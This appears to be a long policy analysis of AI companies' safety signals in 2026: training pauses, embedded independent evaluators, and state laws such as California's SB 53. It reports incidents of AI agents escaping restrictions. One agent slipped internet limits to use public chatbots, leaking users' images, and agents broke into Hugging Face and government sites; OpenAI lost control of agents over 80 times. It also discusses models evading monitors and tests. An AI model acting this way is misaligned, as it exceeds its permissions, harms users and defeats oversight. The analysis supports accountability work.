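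David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. Competition law can make an agreement between rivals risky, but a company doesn't need anyone's permission to delay training its next model. The companies' best defence, made in the employees' statement, is that a developer that slows down alone loses ground and may achieve nothing. This is a strong argument against stopping for years, but a weaker one against a delay of a few weeks, which a company could withstand and which might show rivals that it was serious.

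Anthropic's expected share sale added to the distrust. Investors pay for growth, so critics could doubt that the company would delay a product shortly before selling shares. Critics could also suspect that the warnings were advertising, as they had with GPT-2 and Mythos Preview. Ten days before the essay, Nolan had described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers.

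### What OpenAI did in September

OpenAI paused again in September. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), relays a TechCrunch report that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI disclosed the pause more than two months later, on 30 November.

TechCrunch reported that the pause followed a series of security incidents. In one, an AI agent training on a search task found a gap in OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and used public chatbot services, which led to a leak of users' images. Others involved unauthorised access to government websites. As in August, OpenAI had problems to fix before it could safely continue. OpenAI was also short of computing power for Astra's customers that month, and chips that aren't being used for training can be used to serve customers.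 There is no evidence that the shortage caused the pause, but it would have made the pause less expensive.

OpenAI also postponed its share sale, which may be a signal. A private company can slow down without causing an immediate fall in a public share price, so a developer that expected to need more pauses would have a reason to stay private, even though it would have to wait longer for the money from the sale. But companies often postpone share sales because they expect a poor price or don't want to publish their accounts yet. The postponement would be better evidence of caution if OpenAI had said how it would use the extra freedom.

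### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also proposes legislation, including a power to block models that become more capable without becoming safer to match.

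Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, and other journalists describe several further steps:

- Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens had already moved.
- It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.
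- It limited the use of one frontier model inside the company until it had done more tests.
- It is replacing some outside software with its own code to make its weights harder to steal, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described this pause as ongoing. But Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so any current pause was at most three weeks old.

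By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed these interruptions to training:

| Company | When | What it stopped | Length | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking skills |
| OpenAI | Summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | To gather more evidence of alignment first |
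| Anthropic | Summer | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents during tests |
| OpenAI | September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | No length in press accounts | Security incidents |
| Anthropic | November to January | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | Higher standards for security and alignment |

Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Musk's company, formerly xAI) appear to have announced nothing comparable. Their leaders endorsed the call to slow down, and some of Google's senior staff signed the employees' statement. Rojas notes that Google has continued to update its models frequently.

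The last delay in the table is the most interesting as a signal. Anthropic had no break-in to respond to, and in February it had withdrawn its promise to pause, so fear of being caught breaking a promise can't explain the delay. But a company acting without a rule can choose a convenient time to delay. OpenAI had less chance to do so, because it made its promise before it knew when Astra would be ready.

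### What six weeks cost

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

The actual loss is smaller. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, which Amodei says will recover "some (but far from all)" of the delay. If it recovered a third, Anthropic would lose four weeks, or just under a third of a three-month lead. Anthropic can also use its chips for experiments, for later stages of training or for customers. And a delay reduces a lead only if competitors are delayed less. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on LessWrong, estimated that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. If so, Anthropic may have lost hardly any of its lead over its closest rival.

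A delay can also be expensive for the company without giving society much extra time. Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster at the research group AI Futures Project, used a model of how AI speeds up its own development to estimate the effect of Anthropic's steps. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic has delayed one training run, but the research that makes later runs more effective continues.

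By the same model, the less publicised 14-day wait could matter more. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept to it throughout AI's takeover of AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for legislation would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait is an installment cost, since Anthropic would bear it again with each new frontier model. But Amodei describes it as an experiment, and the company can end it after the first model.

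Moving more than 100 people is significant even in a company of over 5,000, because they come from the teams that train and run its most advanced models, and such specialists are hard to replace. Anthropic can move them back, but while they work on safeguards, its competitors' specialists can keep building better models.

### Other reasons to delay

An opportunist that already planned to wait until January might have announced the same delay. Another LessWrong commenter raised this possibility under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), suggesting that perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would normally have spent the next weeks on later stages of training. The release of two models on 9 November makes this plausible, because companies have other work for their staff and chips around a launch.

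Better security also has commercial value. Even a developer that cared nothing about catastrophes would want to stop thieves from taking its best model.

Companies may also have a political reason to slow down. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for restrictions on AI are growing. A company that expects new laws can hope for more influence over them if it has already shown some restraint.

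The timing of the share sale is harder to interpret. Anthropic didn't announce the delay before 19 November, so the news can't have reduced the $81 billion it raised unless investors had already heard about the delay. Waiting made sense if the company feared that investors would dislike the news, but not if it wanted to advertise its caution to them. However, Amodei said only that the decision was recent, and the company may not have made it much earlier.

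None of these explanations accounts well for the staff moves. A company covering for an ordinary gap between training runs could have announced the delay and left everyone in their jobs. Moving over 100 people off the work that keeps Anthropic ahead is a real sacrifice. Together with the delay, it is moderately good evidence that the company will give up some speed for safety, but weak evidence that it would accept a six-month delay.

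### Who could confirm the November date

Outsiders have only Anthropic's word that it had planned to start the run in November. It had published no date for the run before the essay, and it still hasn't named the model or said when it might release it. Outsiders couldn't verify the delay because they could check neither the original date nor the new one.

Employees are better placed to tell whether the delay is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post expected that someone would blow the whistle if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. Another thought Anthropic wouldn't waste its remaining trust on such a small gain. Both points make an entirely fake delay unlikely, but a company can exaggerate a delay without lying. Managers may have hoped to start in November while most of the staff expected January. As with OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power, a whistleblower would struggle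 to prove which plan was real.

Anthropic could make its next delay easier to check. In April it published hashes so that it could later prove it had found certain software flaws. It could also publish a hash of its training schedule at the start of each quarter, then reveal the schedule if it announced a delay. This would prove that the schedule was written before the announcement, but not that Anthropic had expected to keep to it. The evaluators it has let into the company could look for signs of a real plan, such as chips reserved for the run.

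The end of the delay raises a similar problem. Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, which leaves the decision to Anthropic. In the summer, teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their old jobs. If Anthropic published similar criteria for the January run and let an outsider check whether it had met them, its decision to start on time or late would be more convincing.

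### How others responded

OpenAI responded within hours with a written statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Deutscher, they also wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. 凤凰网 noted that their plan was less detailed than Amodei's and gave no role to government. The pause that OpenAI disclosed that day had happened in September, so Anthropic's delay can't have caused it. By 5 December no competitor had announced a new delay in response, but five days is too short for a company to rearrange its training.

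Amodei expects Anthropic to influence other companies more slowly, through recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz likes this method but worries that some recruits give whatever reason they think Anthropic wants to hear (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz, 2026).

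Mowshowitz also has a broader objection. He thinks the standard that Anthropic wants others to match is "still woefully inadequate", so a race towards it isn't worth much if Anthropic speeds up AI development to stay in front. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that it sometimes does, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. In October, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he had similarly called the company frustrating because it could be the best available and still not good enough. He has said that a long and costly pause would change his mind, but a six-week delay with research continuing falls well short of that.

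### Slowing down as a signal to China

Lifland supports most of the rules Amodei proposes but thinks a much larger gesture is needed. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and "signal seriousness to China", and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, going as slowly as they could without losing. He believes making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slowdown. The American lead is far shorter, so in his view the United States probably can't get the time it needs without an agreement.

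A pause could be more convincing than other costly signals. Patell and Guest showed that a state hoping to dominate its rival would accept almost any sunk cost to gain time. But a pause uses up the lead that would make domination possible, so a state that wanted only to be safe would lose less by pausing than one that meant to exploit its lead. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept working at the same speed, a three-month pause would use up between a quarter and a half of that lead.

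The usual objection to a pause is that China would use it to catch up. Amodei considers stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Chinese officials might also suspect a trick, because American companies would keep their chips and could restart quickly. Those officials would have even more trouble than Americans checking whether the companies had stopped.

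In the earlier example of slowing down first, a careful developer stood to lose 6 or gain 10. The two sides would use different numbers. Someone who shares Lifland's view of the danger might raise the gain from a joint slowdown to 30, and would go first if the chance that China would follow was better than one in six. Someone who thinks losing to China would be a catastrophe might keep the gain at 10 but raise the loss to 30, and would go first only if that chance was above three in four. Two people can therefore agree about how China is likely to respond and still disagree about whether to pause.

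Mowshowitz takes a position between the two on the risk of falling behind. He agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways of holding China back. Amodei's September plan was to coordinate with China while keeping export controls on it. This protects the American lead, but it makes slowing down less reassuring to Chinese leaders, who would see the United States trying to slow them down at the same time.

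Anthropic's six-week delay is a poor signal to China for a similar reason. It comes from one company, which can end it at any time. Anthropic also delayed partly to make its weights harder to steal, and Chinese intelligence services are among those most likely to try. Officials in Beijing could see the delay as an attempt to protect the American lead.

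## Independent evaluators inside AI companies

Outsiders couldn't confirm when Anthropic had planned to start its delayed training run or how much computing power OpenAI gave its Superalignment team, because only company insiders could see the records. In autumn 2026 both companies agreed to let outside assessors work on their premises. An embedded evaluator, an assessor with ongoing access like an employee's, can compare a company's public statements with its private data.

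### What access adds to other signals

Until recently, outside testers usually saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. A model can do harm while the company is still using it internally. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, concluded that testing finished models couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

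Granting access is itself a signal, because a developer with something to hide has more to lose by it. Suppose a developer that grants access gains trust worth 10 and loses 3 in staff time and leaked secrets, and that a damaging published finding would add a loss of 20. If evaluators would publish such a finding about 10% of careful developers and 60% of opportunists, the expected loss is 5 for a careful developer and 15 for an opportunist. Only the careful developer expects to gain more than it loses, so only the careful developer grants access.

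The result depends on what evaluators can see and publish. In this example, an opportunist would also let them in if it could restrict them enough to cut its risk of a damaging report below 35%, and access would then no longer separate the two types. At a 30% risk, for instance, it would expect to lose only 9. A developer that refuses access, like one that stays silent, may only be protecting valuable secrets.

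Amodei made Anthropic's offer in his essay of 12 September, and Sam Altman promised employee-level access at OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, the same day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's. But the government was also pushing for independent evaluation, and both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

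### Two sets of terms

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, describes the six-person team's access to internal tools and systems as almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require METR to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

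OpenAI divided the work among four organisations, which it named on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
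| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site from early December |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; also publishes findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of these agreements in detail. Transluce can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their unedited reasoning. It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends. Transluce rejects the term "employee-like" for this access.

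Transluce's right to publish doesn't cover results about internal-only models, which is a large gap because those may be the models outsiders know least about. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can also take disputes there. That helps if the committee is willing to overrule managers. Helen Toner's experience on an earlier OpenAI board suggests that directors also need reliable information, which an unredacted report would give them.

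Apollo Research agreed to publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Suppose an employee told Apollo Research that managers had refused a safety group the chips they had promised it. Journalists could report this on the word of several anonymous sources, as Kahn did in 2024, but Apollo Research would need documents or OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refused to confirm something, Apollo Research could disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of right "meta-transparency".

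| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Broad and ongoing | Separate scope for each assessment |
| **Publication** | No veto for Anthropic | Assessors write their own reports, with restrictions on some subjects |
| **Redaction** | Anthropic can remove some confidential information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
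| **Delay** | METR published its first high-access assessment a week after finishing it | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| **Ending** | Anthropic can withdraw access | The Apollo Research and Transluce pilots end after a fixed period |

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves credit for acting voluntarily. He also thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention that promise. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, so OpenAI may still keep the promise. For now, an opportunist could accept OpenAI's terms more easily than Anthropic's, because they let evaluators see less of the company.

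### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Independence matters most when an evaluator finds something the company would rather not publish. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report appeared on 20 October, five days after the announcement about access, but METR had agreed to write it under older terms. The review (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*) relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it.

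Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It said they probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly and were very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if they did. METR's best guess was that the risk was low as of July, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to alignment training and safeguards.

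METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld material worsened METR's opinion of the company, because it included examples suggesting that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than readers of the public version would have thought.

Anthropic redacted nothing from the review. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after hearing from the company, mostly to wording, but didn't change any conclusions before publishing it. This is good evidence that METR will publish criticism and that Anthropic will allow it, at least when METR accepts the overall conclusion.

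METR had done something similar in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion because later tests of Claude Opus 4.6 supported it and no one had publicly reported that the model had automated any major field of research. Based on the report alone, METR said, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR published separate reviews of the original report and of the changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could see what the criticism had altered.

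A later assessment was more intrusive. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on training, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

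METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table listing important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

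ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the finding that Anthropic's research was speeding up with Amodei's own calls for a slowdown. The contrast was embarrassing, but Anthropic was two weeks from selling shares to the public, and investors may have liked the finding. The October review is a better test of METR's independence because few investors would have welcomed the news that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked.

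METR has agreed in each review that catastrophic risk was low, and that may have been true. But nobody yet knows what Anthropic would do if, shortly before an important release, its evaluators concluded that the risk was high. If limited capabilities are the main reason to think the models are safe, faster progress will make each finding of low risk go out of date sooner.

### Depending on the company under review

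In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR can't be one. Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

Money creates further ties. METR accepts no payment from AI companies but does accept free tokens, the companies' main product. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, funded the organisation that METR split off from. More recently, METR received $10 million through a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president,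 Daniela Amodei.

Gyges also objects that METR is too small, with about 35 employees. The eleven-week assessment used roughly one full-time evaluator for every 2,000 Anthropic employees. Above all, evaluators whose access depends on the company may hesitate to annoy it. Even honest evaluators might spend less time on a question that they expect to cause trouble.

Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the bank examiners who work inside large American banks. Those examiners also sit among the staff they supervise, so working inside a company doesn't by itself end an evaluator's independence. But examiners work for the government, and a bank can't remove them for writing a harsh report. METR's staff work in a similar setting but have less power.

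Using several evaluators would make each less dependent on one company and might catch more problems. If two evaluators each independently had a 60% chance of finding a problem, both would miss it 16% of the time. OpenAI's four assessors won't provide much of this benefit because they mostly examine different things. A company that chooses its own evaluators can also invite back only the gentler ones.

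METR has tried the reverse arrangement, in which one evaluator examines several companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Each company approved the disclosure of its own non-public information. An evaluator with four companies to study depends less on the goodwill of any one, though it still needs the goodwill of at least some of them.

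Public funding could replace donations from people with shares in AI companies and buy the tokens that evaluators now get for free. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos Preview, is already publicly funded. But a publicly funded evaluator still needs a company's permission to enter, unless the law gives it a right of access. Governments also have their own interests, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

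A standards body could at least stop each company from writing its own rules. Transluce will report its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If a second evaluator can repeat a test, the public doesn't have to rely as heavily on the first evaluator's personal relationships.

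Evaluators disagree about what such standards should require. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them, as independent auditors do in other industries. At OpenAI, Apollo Research will examine the claim that training didn't reward models for subverting control. Cotra, who works at METR, considers companies' claims too vague to verify and wants evaluators to investigate open questions. Cotra also wants them to publish as much of the evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the evaluators.

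Cotra's approach protects better against evaluators who are friendly to the company, because readers don't have to take a verdict on trust. But redaction weakens it more. Cotra wants companies to learn enough from each other's reports to copy safety methods that work, while Anthropic removed evidence because competitors might learn from it.

### Proving good conduct without giving away secrets

Miles Brundage described this difficulty before the 2024 US presidential election. He wanted developers and governments to be able to prove that their AI work was "benign", meaning that it posed no significant danger to third parties, but he pointed out that the information needed to prove this may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. For instance, a full description of how a company protects its models would reassure the public but would also help thieves steal them.

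Giving the information to evaluators instead of the public reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public AI models. In May they probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security. Anthropic and OpenAI have their evaluators work on company equipment, which leaves fewer copies of secrets elsewhere.

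Brundage mainly suggests addressing the secrecy problem with a neutral auditor who confirms a claim without publishing all the evidence. This works best for questions with clear answers. An auditor with the right records could confirm that a training run stopped for two weeks, or that a safety team received 5% of a company's chip-hours, and readers would lose little by not seeing them. They lose much more when the auditor has to interpret ambiguous evidence, as METR did in November.

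He also proposes that rivals disclose information step by step, with each waiting for the other to reciprocate before continuing. Suppose a developer would lose 10 by revealing everything to a rival that gave nothing back. If it split the information into ten equal parts, it would risk only 1 before learning whether the rival would reciprocate. The rival would have a reason to do so as long as it wanted the remaining parts. That reason disappears at the last step, so neither side should leave its most valuable secret until then.

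Cotra reports that private exchanges between AI companies are socially and legally difficult. A company and an evaluator can build trust in stages more easily than two AI companies can. Anthropic let METR review its risk reports for about a year before giving it employee-like access, and OpenAI's pilot with Transluce could lead to broader access in the same way.

Neither method catches a company that shows its auditor the wrong thing. Brundage worries about a laboratory that deceptively chooses which model its auditors see, or a secret data centre built with black-market chips. He proposes whistleblower bounties to deter this by making exposure likely. The scheme would have to avoid rewarding people who leak legitimate secrets, invent accusations or cause the misconduct they report.

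The bounty might also have to be very large. Suppose an engineer would lose $5 million in company shares by reporting a false safety claim, and would have a 50% chance of receiving the bounty. The bounty would have to exceed $10 million for the engineer to expect to gain money by reporting. If the company couldn't take back the shares, a much smaller bounty might be enough.

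## Laws that attach penalties to safety promises

An evaluator can report that a company broke its word but can't punish it. Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to fine the largest developers if they don't follow their own safety frameworks. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

### What California requires

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers that train such models and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths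 or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards and the company's internal use of its models, but the law doesn't specify how strict any of it has to be.

SB 53 also forbids a company from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The exemption doesn't cover the duty to follow the framework, so a company that sincerely misread its framework could still have broken the law.

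Only the state's attorney general can sue, and penalties can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, added the good-faith exemption and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Those protections still cover employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A developer can't use a contract to stop them from telling the attorney general about a violation, as OpenAI's old exit agreements might have done. Outside evaluators working at a company would presumably not be protected.

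SB 53 still lets a company rewrite its promises, as long as it publishes the changed framework and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's original policy was stricter because it required the company to publish a change before acting on it. Under SB 53, a developer could apparently loosen a rule, release a model and publish the new rule afterwards, although leaving the old version online in the meantime might count as misleading.

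New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. California requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to hire any.

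### The first alleged breaches

The first public accusation came within six weeks, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. OpenAI treated it as its first model with "High" hacking ability and said it was "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework also required protections against the model misbehaving, for instance by deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

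In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that these protections were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found that this model couldn't, but the company said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the wording was clear. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

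The Midas Project made a second accusation in September that outsiders could check more easily. In May, OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. In it, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the published reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

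OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as explaining how its practices align with regulations. That doesn't explain the missing tiers, and according to the Midas Project, the older framework doesn't assess loss of control at all. SB 53 requires a company to publish summaries of the assessments its framework calls for, including the results, by the time it releases a model. If the tiers are missing, OpenAI either didn't do the assessments or didn't publish the results, unless it can show that its other tests are equivalent.

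The break-in at Hugging Face in July exposed a gap in the law. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI didn't have to tell the state about it, because nobody died or was injured and the models were taking part in a safety evaluation. The second reason is debatable, because the law exempts deceptive behaviour only in tests designed to elicit it, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not whether models would deceive their developer. If OpenAI had reported the break-in to the state, the report would still have been exempt from California's public records law.

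### The state sues OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office opened an investigation of the break-in in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Bonta sued the company on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies and of assuring the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that they had escaped.

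The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful practices as well as deceptive ones, so the state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its case. No developer is known to have paid a penalty under SB 53.

OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to the complaint as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Outsiders learned of the difference because the state could demand answers. The attorney general says OpenAI still withheld details of the incidents. In Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman says that the suit singles out one company for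 a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has been open about its efforts to fix it. No court has yet ruled on the accusations.

The suit also shows that voluntary promises, such as the White House pledges of 2023, always carried some legal risk, because a company that misleads the public about safety can face a consumer protection case even if no AI law mentions its promise.

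### Fines and the revenue from a release

In the earlier example, a fine had to exceed the value of the trust that a safety pledge earns in order to deter an opportunist. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is unlikely to do so. Even the smallest company subject to the law's strictest duties takes in about $1.4 million a day, more than the maximum fine. Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, put Anthropic's annual revenue at nearly $20 billion in early 2026, which is about $1 million every 26 minutes.

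Suppose a new model would add a tenth to that revenue, or $2 billion a year. Delaying it by six weeks would cost the company about $230 million, as much as 230 maximum fines. Even if the maximum had stayed at the original $10 million, the delay would cost as much as 23 fines.

The size of a penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If each missing tier in the September accusation were a separate violation, three releases and four categories would make twelve, for a maximum of $12 million at $1 million each. The Unfair Competition Law allows only $2,500 per violation by each defendant. With both OpenAI entities named in the suit liable, the maximum would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents and $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers.

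The other remedies Bonta wants could matter more than the fines. He has asked the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. If the court can work out what those profits were, taking them away would remove the financial reason to break a promise, however large the company is.

A ruling could also increase the audience cost of breaking a promise. Critics of the Claude 3 release couldn't agree on what promise Anthropic had broken. Customers and recruits would find it harder to dismiss a judge's finding that a company broke a written rule than a watchdog's accusation.

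### When everyone has to comply

A penalty for false statements makes a safety promise harder to fake, but outsiders learn less from a promise that the law requires. Suppose careful developers are three times as likely as opportunists to publish a safety framework voluntarily, the same ratio as for delayed releases in the earlier example of noisy signals. Seeing a framework would then raise an outsider's confidence that a developer is careful from 50% to 75%. If the law makes every developer publish one, the framework's existence leaves that confidence at 50%.

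Outsiders can still learn from what a company does beyond its legal duty. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue can publish a framework even though it doesn't have to. A larger one can give outside evaluators access, as Anthropic and OpenAI have, although outsiders may learn less from this too once Illinois's audits begin.

SB 53 also lets companies decide how much to promise in the frameworks it requires, and that choice could be very informative. An opportunist would be less willing to make a demanding promise that a court can enforce than to make the same promise in a blog post. Outsiders trying to tell developers apart should therefore compare the commitments in their legally binding documents.

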